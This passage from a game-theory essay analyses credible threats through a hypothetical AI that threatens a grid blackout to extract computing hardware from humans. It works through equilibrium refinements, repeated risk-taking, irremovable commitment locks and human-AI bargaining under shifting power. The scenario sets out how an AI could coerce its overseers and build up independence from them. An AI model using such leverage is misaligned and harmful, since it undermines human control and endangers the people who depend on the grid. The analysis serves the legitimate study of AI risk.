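Now suppose that a backup would also let the humans dismantle the AI if it backed down, an outcome the AI values at −8, and that the other payoffs stay the same. After a plain refusal the AI would still rather back down, but after a refusal with backup it would rather cause the blackout. Since it can't tell which has happened, it compares −5 from a blackout with an expected −8m from backing down, where m is the probability it assigns to a refusal with backup. It prefers the blackout if m is above 5/8.

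"Refuse plainly, back down" is a sequential equilibrium of this game. The AI expects a plain refusal, so m is zero and it backs down. But "concede, carry out" is now a sequential equilibrium too. The humans never refuse, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine m, and we can make m as high as we like by assuming that accidental refusals usually come with a backup. The equilibrium is also trembling-hand perfect, because under Selten's definition a strategy needs to survive only one pattern of small mistakes.

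Requiring strategies to survive every pattern would eliminate this threat, but Wolitzky shows that some games have no equilibrium that meets this requirement. Theorists have therefore tried to work out which beliefs are reasonable, and their proposals give different answers in this game.

One proposal is to treat all mistakes as equally likely. Then m is one half, backing down gives the AI −4 on average, and the threat fails.

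Myerson's proper equilibrium, proposed in 1978, assumes that worse mistakes are far less likely. If the humans expect a blackout, refusing without a backup is the worse mistake, since it gives them −10 instead of −4. An AI that sees a refusal should then be almost certain that there is a backup, so proper equilibrium doesn't rule out the threat. Wolitzky objects that people may try harder to avoid worse mistakes, but this should make such mistakes less likely, not infinitely less likely. The objection to the general definition is fair, but it doesn't help the humans much here, because the threat still works as long as accidental refusals with a backup are more than five-thirds as likely as accidental refusals without one.

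Forward induction treats an unexpected move as deliberate if there is a sensible reason for it. Humans who refuse on purpose must think a blackout is fairly unlikely, or they would have conceded. With these payoffs, their best choice is to refuse without building the backup if they put the probability of a blackout below one in seven, and to refuse and build it if they put the probability between one in seven and one in three. So a deliberate refusal could come with or without the backup, and the AI would have to guess how likely the humans had thought a blackout was.

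The humans can avoid this if they can prove to the AI that they have no backup. The AI would then know that backing down gives it 0, and the threat would be incredible again. In this game, the threat is believable because the AI can't tell whether the humans have a backup, even if they never build one.

### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Sequential equilibrium can be awkward to use because one has to find a sequence of strategies that justifies the beliefs. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, call its consistency requirement "unintuitive and hard to verify". Much applied work instead uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which keeps sequential rationality but has simpler conditions on beliefs.

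The name covers several definitions. The weakest requires beliefs to follow Bayes' rule only at information sets that the players reach with positive probability. This is enough to remove the threat in the table above, since no belief could justify it. But it does not restrict beliefs at other information sets, and as *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) points out, it can accept equilibria that are not subgame perfect.

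Suppose, in the version of the tree where the humans first refuse and then decide whether to build the backup, that the backup still exposes the AI to being dismantled but starts too slowly to help in a sudden blackout. Building it would then lower the humans' payoff by 1 whatever the AI did, so they plan not to build it after a refusal. Under the weakest definition, the AI may still believe that they have built it, and so cut the power. The humans concede to avoid this, even though the AI's belief contradicts their plan.

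Stricter definitions rule this out by applying Bayes' rule again after the surprise. The humans' strategy specifies no backup after a refusal, so the AI must believe there is none, and it backs down. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* uses a definition of this kind, which is weaker than sequential equilibrium but always implies subgame perfection. Since the choice of definition can affect whether a threat survives, Wolitzky advises authors to state which one they use.

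Konicki and colleagues use Bonanno's definition of equilibrium, which ranks positions by plausibility. A surprised player gives positive probability only to the most plausible positions in its information set. Their algorithm computes these equilibria for two-player games. They prove that it works for zero-sum games, in which self-harming threats serve no purpose. For other games they rely on experiments, in which the algorithm performed well.

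Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is especially useful when players don't know each other's types. A player's type consists of the private facts, such as its goals or capabilities, that determine its payoffs. In the model, chance determines each player's type at the start, and only that player observes it. The others begin with a probability for each type and update it by Bayes' rule as they watch the player act. Each player's strategy must be optimal given these beliefs, and the beliefs must fit the strategies. We can then analyse cases where humans are unsure whether an AI would really prefer a blackout to backing down, or where a threatener builds a reputation over many encounters, as in Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982).

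Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is simpler than sequential equilibrium and often gives the same results in games where players can see each other's actions and only their types are hidden. According to Wolitzky, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed that their version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium coincides with sequential equilibrium in these games if each player has at most two possible types.

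## What a costly threat can extract without commitment

So far the AI has had only one chance to carry out its threat. A real threatener can often repeat its demand and decide again the next day, which might make an incredible threat more effective. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) studied a threatener who cannot commit to carrying out the threat if the victim refuses, or to holding back if the victim pays. The threatener can carry out the threat only once. They found that if doing so is costly, the threatener gets nothing, however long the interaction lasts.

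Lecture slides from the University of Helsinki, *Schelling on bargaining* (2005), work through a model of this kind. In each period the victim chooses a payment, which may be zero, and the threatener then decides whether to carry out the threat. Carrying it out ends the game; otherwise the next period begins. Both sides discount later payoffs.

In the power-grid example, a blackout gives the AI −5 and ends the game. If the AI holds back forever, it gets at least 0, even if the humans never pay. Holding back is therefore better whatever has happened before. The humans know this, so they pay nothing in any subgame perfect equilibrium. This argument doesn't depend on there being a last period, so it also covers games without an end. A more elaborate threat, such as a blackout after three missed payments, also fails, because after the third missed payment the AI still chooses between −5 and at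 least 0.

The AI can't accept the loss from a blackout for the sake of a later gain, as people often do with losses, because a blackout leaves it with nothing to bargain over.

### When the threatener would gain from the harm

Suppose instead that a blackout would give the AI 2, so its announcement is a warning. Since the humans would lose 10, they might want to buy the AI off with a single payment of 4. Both sides would be better off with the payment and no blackout than with a blackout and no payment. But once the AI has the money, it still gains 2 by cutting the power, so it does. The humans foresee this and don't pay, even though they believe the threat.

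Spreading the payments over a fixed number of periods doesn't help. In the last period, the AI will cut the power whether or not the humans pay, so the humans don't pay. In the period before, the AI gains nothing by waiting, so it cuts the power then, and the humans again have no reason to pay. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the blackout happens in the first.

Shavell and Spier found that when there is no last period, a stream of payments can prevent the harm, because the threatener would lose the later payments by carrying out the threat. Suppose both sides value a payoff next period at 90% of the same payoff now, and the humans pay p every period. After each payment, the AI can either cause a blackout, which gives it 2, or hold back and receive future payments worth 9p. It holds back if p is at least about 0.22. Paying forever costs the humans 10p, which is no worse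 than the blackout if p is at most 1. Any constant payment between these limits can be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium.

If the humans ever pay less, both sides expect no more payments and an immediate blackout. These expectations support each other, because an AI that expects no payments does best to cut the power at once, and humans who expect a blackout regardless have no reason to pay. But both sides could also hold these expectations from the beginning, in which case the blackout happens in the first period, so the theory shows only that payments can keep the peace.

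*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) notes that medieval cities bought peace with annual contributions to stronger neighbours, and that the Mongols collected modest but regular tributes. A lump sum can work if it removes the reason to attack. According to a legend the paper mentions, the Romans gave Attila all their gold, which made Rome less worth conquering. Humans who had to make concessions to an AI that would gain from a blackout should therefore prefer to give it access to hardware one month at a time and keep the ability to withdraw it. If they handed over the hardware permanently, the AI would have no reason to hold back afterwards.

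### Running a risk of disaster

Schwarz and Sonin change the result about costly threats by giving the aggressor an option between peace and all-out war. The aggressor can take a step, seen by the victim, that leads to war with some probability. If war doesn't break out, the two sides are back where they were, and the aggressor can take the step again. A threat to create a risk of disaster, rather than to cause it for certain, is called a probabilistic threat.

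Suppose the AI can overload a substation in full view of the humans, with a probability r that the whole grid fails. A grid failure gives the same payoffs as the blackout. There is no known last round, neither side discounts the future, and a single concession ends the game. Now consider these strategies:

- The humans concede, unless the AI has ever let a refusal pass without running the risk. In that case they refuse for good.
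- The AI runs the risk after every refusal. If it ever fails to do so, it never runs the risk again.

After a refusal, the AI gets −5 with probability r. With probability 1 − r the grid survives and the humans concede next, which gives the AI 3. If it lets the refusal pass, it gets 0 because the humans will never concede. It therefore runs the risk if

3(1 − r) − 5r ≥ 0,

which means that r is at most 0.375.

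The humans can concede immediately, for a payoff of −2, or refuse once and concede after the AI has run the risk, for an expected payoff of −10r − 2(1 − r) = −2 − 8r. Refusing is worse however small the risk is, because they end up conceding anyway unless the grid fails first. Refusing more than once would only add to the risk.

| Risk per step | AI's payoff from running it | Humans' payoff from refusing once, if the AI runs it |
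|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.6 | −2.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | −2.8 |
| 0.375 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −6 |
| 1 | −5 | −10 |

The last row is the original threat, which the AI would not carry out. If the risk is 0.375 or less, the humans concede at once and the AI never has to overload anything.

This threat passes the earlier test because E, the AI's payoff from carrying it out, is now 3 − 8r instead of −5. The concession's value now counts because the AI will probably still have a grid to bargain with after taking the risk. If the concession were worth 300 to the AI, it would accept a risk of up to 98%.

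The limit of 0.375 applies to the total risk the AI expects to run. If each step carried a 10% risk and the AI expected the humans to hold out for four steps, it would still go ahead, since the chance of disaster over four steps is 34%. If it expected them to hold out for five, the chance would be 41%, and it would give up before the first step. So the humans would be safe if they could convince the AI that they would hold out for five steps. But their threat to hold out has the same credibility problem as the AI's original threat, because at every step they would do better to concede.

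In Schwarz and Sonin's general model, the victim pays continuously and the aggressor can extract almost everything the victim would lose in a war, even though war would hurt the aggressor too. They illustrate this with the French diplomat d'Eon, who quarrelled with the ambassador in London and refused an order to return home. D'Eon had secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain, and threatened to reveal them unless the king provided money and permission to stay in England. The French court didn't take this very seriously, since publishing the letters would have made d'Eon a despised traitor in both countries. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with small pieces of the correspondence and vague hints about the rest. Each hint might have led the English to look for and steal the documents, and France granted the request.

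### What the result depends on

The threat works only if the AI can't prevent the disaster once it has taken the risky step. If it could still stop the failure from spreading through the grid, it would, and the humans would have nothing to fear. The AI therefore has to give up some control over the outcome, though much less than if it installed a device that carried out the whole threat automatically. The humans also have to be able to see the step, or they couldn't tell whether the AI had taken it after a refusal.

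The threat can work only if there is no known last round. Suppose both sides know that there will be exactly 100 rounds. If the humans refuse in round 100, running the risk would lower the AI's expected payoff by 5r and could not win it a concession, so the AI wouldn't run it. The humans therefore refuse in round 100. In round 99, the AI knows that they will refuse in the next round whatever it does, so it again has no reason to run the risk, and the humans refuse. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the humans never concede, and they wouldn't if there were a thousand rounds either.

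The game doesn't have to last forever, as long as the players never know that they have reached the last round. Suppose that after each round there is a 90% chance of another. The AI's condition becomes 2.7(1 − r) − 5r ≥ 0, so it accepts a risk of up to 35%. But the humans now have a reason to refuse, since the game may end before they have to concede. They prefer to concede only if r is above about 2.4%. Discounting the future at 10% per round has the same effect. In either case, the threat works only if the risk is neither too small nor too large.

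Schwarz and Sonin add that a blackmailer who can inflict harm only a finite number of times gets nothing in any subgame perfect equilibrium. An AI that can permanently shut down five substations has this problem even if the humans can concede between shutdowns and there is no time limit. The AI wouldn't shut down the fifth, because that would hurt it and leave it with no further threat. The humans would then have no reason to concede after the fourth shutdown, so the AI wouldn't carry out that one either, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier shutdown. Risking a disaster avoids this problem because the AI can take the risk again if no disaster happens. Short power cuts that the AI could repeat indefinitely would also work, if each one hurt it by less than the 3 it hoped to gain.

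The remaining assumption is that the humans refuse for good once the AI has let a refusal pass, which gives the AI a reason to run the risk. But nothing physical has changed at that point, and the AI could overload the substation just as well the next day. The humans' refusal is rational only because they expect the AI never to run the risk again, and the AI's restraint is rational only because it expects them never to concede. If both had these expectations from the start, there would be no concession and no risk. That is also a subgame perfect equilibrium, so in this model a costly threat can extract something but won't necessarily do so.

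Schwarz and Sonin also construct equilibria in which the victim regularly stops paying and the aggressor regularly runs the risk, and they suggest that the IRA's attacks and the British government's slow concessions may fit this pattern. The fit is weak evidence for the model, because the model allows so many patterns. They also argue that a nuclear arsenal is less useful for extracting concessions than an equally destructive air force, because an air force can inflict harm in small amounts. This argument fits poorly with their own result, because a nuclear power can also make probabilistic threats by taking steps that only raise the risk of nuclear war.

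### Lawsuits with divided costs

Dividing the cost of a threat can also help make it credible in a game with a known end, if the last step is profitable on its own. Bebchuk (1996) showed this for lawsuits in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*. In his example, the plaintiff expects a judgment of 100, but a full lawsuit would cost each side 140. If each had to pay it all at once, the plaintiff would lose 40 by suing, and the threat would be incredible.

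Now suppose each side spends 70 in each of two stages, and they can settle before either stage. After the first stage, the plaintiff can spend another 70 to get 100, so it has reason to continue. Continuing would cost the defendant 170, the judgment of 100 plus another 70 in costs. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement between 30 and 170 to continuing. If each side is equally likely to make the final offer, the average settlement is 100.

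Before the first stage, the plaintiff can therefore spend 70 to reach a settlement of 100, so the threat to begin the lawsuit is also credible. As Grundfest and Huang (2006) explain in *The Unexpected Value of Litigation*, the same bargaining then produces a settlement of 100 at the outset, and neither side spends anything. Unlike the plaintiff in Rasmusen's model, who had to prepay a lawyer before making the demand, this plaintiff only needs to be willing to spend the money in stages. In a companion paper, *On Divisibility and Credibility*, Bebchuk (1996) found that dividing the costs more finely may help the plaintiff and can never hurt.

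By backward induction, the threat of Bebchuk's plaintiff is credible and that of the AI with five substations is not, because the plaintiff gains from the last stage of the lawsuit while the AI loses from the last shutdown. Dividing the AI's loss of 5 differently would not change this, since no part of the blackout benefits it. To make its threat credible without commitment, the AI needs a game without a known end.

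Bebchuk's result also depends on how the two sides bargain. The plaintiff will pay for the first stage only if the later settlement is above 70. Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, object that offers in settlement talks aren't final. Between the stages, the defendant can answer any demand with an offer of 30. The plaintiff can't do better by going to court, so threatening to do so gives the defendant no reason to pay more. A settlement of 30 doesn't justify spending 70 on the first stage, so the original threat is incredible.

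They argue that dividing costs helps defendants instead. Suppose a claim is worth 200, and the defendant can raise a defence that costs each side 140 and lowers the claim to 100. The defendant would not pay 140 all at once to save 100. But if the costs come in two equal stages, a defendant who has completed the first will pay 70 for the second to save 100. At that point the plaintiff expects to win 100 and spend another 70, and so will settle for 30. The first stage is therefore worth paying for, since it reduces the settlement from 200 to 30. The plaintiff would have to spend 70 in that stage to get 30, and so drops the case. Their objection to Bebchuk is convincing when the defendant can always make a counter-offer, but a defendant who faces a real deadline may not be able to make one.

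New information can also undo the threat. Grundfest and Huang add a court ruling between Bebchuk's two stages that makes the case worth either 130 or 70, with equal probability. After the bad ruling, the plaintiff would have to spend 70 to win 70 and so drops the case, while after the good one the parties settle for 130. The plaintiff's average recovery is 65, which is less than the first stage costs, so the plaintiff never sues. If the possible values are instead 180 and 20, the average recovery is 90 and the threat is credible again. Widening the spread can therefore help the plaintiff, who can drop the case after a bad ruling and settle for more after a good one.

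### When each concession makes the AI stronger

The probabilistic threat worked on the assumption that one concession ends the game. But the AI demands computing hardware, which might strengthen its next demand. Suppose each concession lets it move some of its computers off the grid, reducing its loss from a blackout by 2. If it considers only the next concession, the AI would accept a blackout risk of up to 37.5% at first, 50% after one concession and 75% after two. After the third, it would gain 1 from a blackout, so it would want to cut the power anyway, and the humans would have to keep rewarding it for holding back.

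Each concession lowers the humans' payoff by 2, so five concessions lower it as much as a blackout. If the humans expect to make more than five, they should refuse the first demand, even if they are certain that refusing will cause a blackout. An AI that cannot promise to stop making demands may therefore fail to get the first concession.

Schwarz and Sonin found that payments can sometimes keep the peace even when they strengthen an aggressor who would gain from war. If both sides value each additional unit of resources equally, a rising stream of payments can make the aggressor willing to wait. In one of their examples, war would bring the aggressor 1 per period if it had received no payments, and more if it was already receiving them. The payments rise towards a limit of about 1.62 per period. But peace may be impossible if losses hurt the victim more as it becomes poorer. In another example,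 the payments needed to prevent war grow without limit, and the victim prefers to fight immediately.

Goldstein, a philosopher, applies similar reasoning to humans and AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He starts from the bargaining model of war, in which two sides divide a stock of resources and fighting destroys part of it. If each side has a 50% chance of winning everything and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40%. Goldstein argues that humans and AI may still fight, either because they disagree about who would win or because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

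The second problem arises when one side is becoming stronger. Suppose there are five periods, and the winner of a war controls the resources in all the remaining ones. If humans fight in the first period, they can expect 0.4 of the resources in each period, or 2 in total. If they wait, their chance of winning falls to 10%, and an AI with all the bargaining power could then limit them to 0.08 per period. Even if the AI gave them everything in the first period, they would get only 1.32 in total, so they would do better to fight now. Both sides would be better off than in a war if the AI promised humans half of the resources in every period and kept its promise, but nothing would make it do so once it was stronger.

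Goldstein also discusses bargains that themselves change the balance of power. Letting an AI improve itself a little makes it a little more powerful, and an AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker. Meeting a demand for hardware would also shift power. He draws on work by the political scientist James Fearon, which suggests that rational parties may be able to bargain through gradual shifts in power, and he considers sudden shifts more dangerous. Among other things, Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. In the grid example, humans could try to offer something that the AI values but cannot use to reduce its dependence on the grid.

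*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans and AI bargaining over how to divide one unit of resources. Mutualism here means that both do better together than they would without each other. The division depends on what each side would get if bargaining failed, which for humans may be less than they had before AI existed. Both sides can therefore peacefully accept an agreement that leaves humans worse off than if they had never built the AI.

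If the AI does not care about humans, humans can stay better off than before only if they have enough leverage. Their leverage is the fraction of the AI's potential output that depends on human cooperation, plus the fraction they can make the AI lose if bargaining fails. Mohseni shows that this sum must exceed the share of resources humans need to be as well off as before. Suppose 30% of the AI's output depends on humans and they can impose a loss of 10%. Their leverage is then 40%, which is not enough if they need half of the resources. Off-grid computers would reduce the leverage of humans who run the grid.

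The commitment result has two periods. After the first, humans can keep the current agreement by halting the transition to a more capable and independent AI. If they don't halt it, the two sides bargain again with the AI in a stronger position. Humans halt if the later agreement would give them less than the current one. Suppose the current agreement gives each side 5, and the later one would give humans 3 and the AI 12. Humans would halt, even if a different later division would give them 6 and the AI 9. Mohseni proves that if the AI can commit to a later division, humans halt only when no available division would make one side better off without hurting the other.

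An AI that cares enough about humans also avoids the loss, since humans can then expect an acceptable agreement without a promise. But in Mohseni's numerical example, moderate care makes wasteful halting more common, because it improves the first agreement and so gives humans more to lose by continuing. Preventing such halting entirely takes nearly the maximum amount of care.

The model takes the costs of failed bargaining as given, whether or not either side would choose to inflict them. This may not matter much for the AI's leverage, since Mohseni points out that humans could lose land and energy to an AI that simply wanted them for itself, but it matters more for the humans' leverage. If shutting down data centres would hurt humans more than giving way to the AI, their threat to do so is not credible, and it should not count as leverage unless they can bind themselves or run a risk as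 the grid AI did.

Mohseni recommends that humans build devices now, while they can still halt the transition, to commit AI to future terms. A device built later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. Even a device built early would have to bind an AI that might eventually be able to outwit the device's enforcers.

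## Binding oneself to carry out a threat

A single threat to cause a blackout with certainty failed because the AI could still back down after a refusal. The threat might succeed if the AI first made a commitment, a step that removes the option of backing down or attaches a penalty to it. A commitment changes the subgame that follows a refusal, so that the threatener no longer has a better option than carrying out the threat.

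Suppose the AI moves first and can install a lock, a mechanism that nobody can remove and that cuts the power if the humans refuse. The humans see whether the AI has installed the lock, then concede or refuse.

| AI's first move | Humans' choice | What follows | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | Concede | Game ends | 3 | −2 |
| No lock | Refuse | AI backs down | 0 | 0 |
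| No lock | Refuse | AI carries out the threat | −5 | −10 |
| Lock | Concede | Game ends | 3 | −2 |
| Lock | Refuse | The lock cuts the power | −5 | −10 |

If there is a lock, refusing gives the humans −10 and conceding gives them −2, so they concede and the AI gets 3. If there is no lock, the AI would back down after a refusal, so the humans refuse and the AI gets 0. The AI therefore installs the lock. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the humans concede if they see a lock and refuse if they don't.

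The lock only removes the AI's choice of backing down, since the AI could already cause a blackout, yet its payoff rises from 0 to 3. Schelling's version of this paradox is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, from reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory rather than the book itself.

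Slantchev finds the same effect in a crisis where two states decide simultaneously whether to escalate. A state that escalates alone gets 1 and the other gets −1, while mutual escalation gives both −5. In the equilibrium he considers most reasonable, each state escalates with probability one in five and gets −0.2 on average. If one state first visibly removes its option of holding back, it gets 1, because its opponent then prefers to hold back.

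A commitment can also keep the option of backing down but attach a penalty to it. With a penalty of 6, the AI would get −6 by backing down and −5 by cutting the power, so the threat would be credible. Schelling gives the example of a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. At a price of $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. A seller who knows about the bet has to choose between selling for $16,000 and not selling to him.

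### Burned bridges, agents and reputations

Burning one's bridges is the simplest kind of commitment, and the name comes from armies that literally did so. Slantchev gives the example of Hernán Cortés, who beached his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat. Cutting off an opponent's retreat is usually a mistake. Slantchev points out that the Trojans in the *Iliad* keep trying to burn the ships the Greeks would need to go home.

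A threatener can also hand the decision to someone else. Schelling gives two reasons why this might work. The agent may have instructions that nobody can change in time, like a negotiator whose board of directors will not meet again for months. Or the agent may have different incentives. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist, because it has to think about its reputation in later accidents. Slantchev describes Cold War proposals to give West Germany direct control over some of NATO's nuclear weapons, on the theory that Germans would be more willing than Americans to use them against a Soviet invasion. In the grid example, the AI could leave the decision to another system that would lose nothing in a blackout.

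Staking one's reputation works like the buyer's bet. A union that negotiates with many employers can announce its demand publicly, so that backing down would weaken it in its other negotiations. Schelling notes that the other side must be able to identify an audience that will learn both the demand and the final outcome, and an employer who anticipates the tactic may insist on secret talks. An AI that dealt with only one group of humans, in private, would have no reputation to stake.

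Some commitments make retreat intolerable but still possible. Slantchev explains the American troops in Western Europe this way. They were too few to stop the Soviet army, but an invader would have had to kill large numbers of them, and the United States would then have been very unlikely to stay out of the war.

Real commitments are often partial, and their strength can depend on what the parties demand. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) models the ability to commit as coming from the cost of conceding, which depends on the players' own demands. When these costs become very high, the model has a single outcome, the Kalai bargaining solution, which divides the gains in a fixed proportion. Neither bargainer can simply dictate terms, as the AI with its lock can, because both can try to commit.

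### What a commitment needs in order to work

The lock has to be hard for both the AI and the humans to remove. Suppose removing it after a refusal would lower the AI's payoff by 2. The AI would then get −2 by removing the lock and −5 by leaving it in place, so it would remove it, and the humans, expecting this, would refuse. The lock holds only if removing it would lower the AI's payoff by more than 5. Similarly, if the humans could disarm the lock at a loss of 1, they would refuse, disarm it and end up with −1 instead of −2.

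Contracts are weaker commitments than they look because the parties can agree to cancel them. Schelling observes that the seller of the house can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party should accept, since otherwise the buyer will pay $16,000 and the third party will win nothing. Bets with many people would be harder to cancel, because the seller would have to negotiate with all of them.

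Even if the lock might fail or someone might disarm it, the humans are still willing to concede as long as refusing leaves at least a one-in-five chance of a blackout.

The humans must also know about the lock before they choose. Otherwise they will refuse as before, and the lock will have reduced the AI's payoff from 0 to −5. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday device that no one can stop, but has not told the Americans. Announcing a lock is not enough, because an AI without one would have good reason to make the same announcement.

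This gives the humans a reason to avoid finding out. According to Schelling, a party known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage because the other side's commitment cannot influence it. If the AI knew that the humans would decide without learning whether there was a lock, it would gain nothing by installing one. But this defence works only if the AI knows that they aren't looking. If it wrongly thought that they were, it might install the lock, and they would refuse and suffer the blackout.

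Finally, the harm must depend on what the victim does. If the lock would cut the power regardless, the humans would have no reason to concede. A lock that sometimes misfires has the same defect to a smaller degree. Let e be the probability that it cuts the power after the humans concede. By the same arithmetic as for the overloaded substation, the AI's expected payoff from installing the lock is 3 − 8e, so the lock is worth nothing to it if e reaches 37.5%.

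The humans' payoff from conceding is −2 − 8e. If p is the probability of a blackout after a refusal, they are willing to concede when

10p ≥ 2 + 8e.

When p is 1, this holds for any e, because even a very unreliable promise of safety is better than a certain blackout. The AI therefore has more reason than the humans to worry about misfires. If the lock works only 60% of the time after a refusal, the humans stop conceding when e exceeds one half, but the AI would give up on the lock at a lower e.

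Slantchev's account of American bombers in the Cold War shows how hard it is to keep e low and p high together. Many bombers were always in the air, and in a crisis they would head for their targets unless they received an order to turn back. A radio failure could have started a war after the crisis was over. Under the fail-safe procedure, the bombers instead flew to holding points outside Soviet territory and went home unless they received an order to attack. That made an accidental war less likely, but someone now had to give the order, which restored the chance to back down.

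An automatic threat also needs an exact definition of refusal. Slantchev describes salami tactics, in which the victim of a threat takes steps too small to trigger it, such as sending military advisers to East Germany, then a few tanks, then a division. Humans facing a lock might deliver the hardware a little at a time or deliver slightly less than the AI demanded. A demand for action also needs a deadline, or the victim can delay. A stricter definition would make the lock more likely to treat an honest delay as a refusal, which would raise e.

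### When the victim's view is slightly blurred

The humans in the example can see with certainty whether the AI has installed the lock. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second player observes can eliminate the advantage of committing first.

Suppose installing the lock lowers the AI's payoff by 0.1, and the humans get a report on whether the AI has installed it that is wrong 1% of the time. If they are certain that the AI has installed the lock, they will treat a report of "no lock" as a mistake and concede anyway. The AI would then gain 0.1 by not installing the lock, because it would still get its concession. So there is no equilibrium in which the AI installs the lock for certain. In the only equilibrium where neither side randomises, the AI doesn't install the lock and the humans refuse, whatever the report.

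If using the lock carried no expected loss, the AI would gain nothing by skipping it, and the equilibrium in which it uses the lock with certainty would survive. But any real mechanism might misfire, so using one would normally carry at least some expected loss.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. They showed that when the noise is small, the kind of game Bagwell analysed always has a mixed equilibrium with an outcome close to the one under perfect observation.

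The grid game also has such an equilibrium. The AI installs the lock about 96% of the time. The humans always concede after a report of "lock" and refuse about 3.5% of the time after a report of "no lock". Errors are rare, but the AI also rarely omits the lock, so the probability that it is installed after a report of "no lock" is exactly one in five. This leaves the humans indifferent between conceding and refusing. They refuse just often enough to make the lock worth installing. The AI gets almost 2.9, about what it would get if the humans could see for certain whether the lock was installed.

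There is also a mixed equilibrium in which the AI hardly ever installs the lock and gets close to 0. In theory, a slightly noisy commitment can therefore be worth nearly its full value or almost nothing. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved more generally that, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs, small noise leaves equilibria close to at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise.

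Looking may also lower the second player's payoff. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) showed that in many standard games, even a small loss from observing the first player has the same effect on payoffs as no observation, because a second player who is sure what it would see has no reason to look. The grid game is an exception once we allow randomising. If inspecting for a lock lowers the humans' payoff by 0.02, there is an equilibrium in which the AI installs the lock 99% of the time. The humans inspect one time in thirty, which is enough to keep the AI from skipping the lock, and otherwise concede without inspecting.

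*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested Bagwell's prediction on students in Berlin. A first player chose between two actions, and a second player replied after seeing a signal of that choice. Under perfect observation, the first player could earn 4.80 marks by committing to the Stackelberg choice, compared with 3.20 in the equilibrium where the first player has no advantage. The signal was always correct, wrong 1% of the time or wrong 10% of the time, with 20 pairs of players in each condition.

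| First players (of 20) who chose the commitment | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect signal | 15 | 14 |
| Signal wrong 1% of the time | 13 | 19 |
| Signal wrong 10% of the time | 7 | 14 |

Noise initially deterred the first players, but they learned that the second players would follow the signal. Players with the perfect signal did slightly worse by the end, apparently because some were bored. These results are evidence against Bagwell's prediction as a description of behaviour. The players were choosing actions in a stylised market, not making threats, so nobody risked a disaster by committing to an action the other side might misread. In the grid game, the AI can lose 5 if a lock is misread.

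*Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (Adolph and Wolfstetter, 1996) applies Bagwell's idea to a threat. In its model, a chain store faces a different possible competitor in each of several towns and wants to deter them all by threatening price wars. The store loses 1 in a price war and gets 0 if it shares a market. With a small probability, the store can bind itself at the start to a plan for every town, and the competitors receive a slightly unreliable signal of that plan.

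They show that a store able to bind itself would not choose a plan that includes a price war. In the last town where the plan includes one, the war is worth planning only if it keeps the competitor there away. But a store that could not bind itself would copy the plan in earlier towns, so the competitor could not tell from the store's behaviour which kind it faced. Since stores that can bind themselves are rare, the competitor would enter. The committed store would then do better to leave this price war out of its plan, and the same argument applies to any other plan that includes one. Competitors therefore enter every town and the store never fights.

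Adolph and Wolfstetter do not let the store commit to a random plan, and they acknowledge that allowing this might restore an equilibrium in which commitment has value. Their result is therefore open to the same objection as Bagwell's. Small errors of observation probably protect the humans less than these results first suggest. The humans would be safer if they could not observe the lock at all and the AI knew this.

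### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can make commitments visible because one program can read another's code. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program to act for it, and each program receives the other's code before choosing an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) interprets programs broadly as commitment devices, such as model weights, company bylaws and constitutions, whose inner workings are open to the other side.

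The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual numbers, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both defect.

Now suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. This cooperation holds because each program is committed to defecting against any different program, so a player who switched would get at most 1.

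This equilibrium is fragile, since two programs that behave identically but differ in one variable name would defect against each other. Later programs search for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperate only if they find one. Two copies of such a program appear stuck, because each seems to need a proof of its own cooperation before cooperating. Duclaux and colleagues explain that both copies still find the proof if they can search through sufficiently long proofs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, instead consider programs that run each other's code, which also makes them less sensitive to how the code is written.

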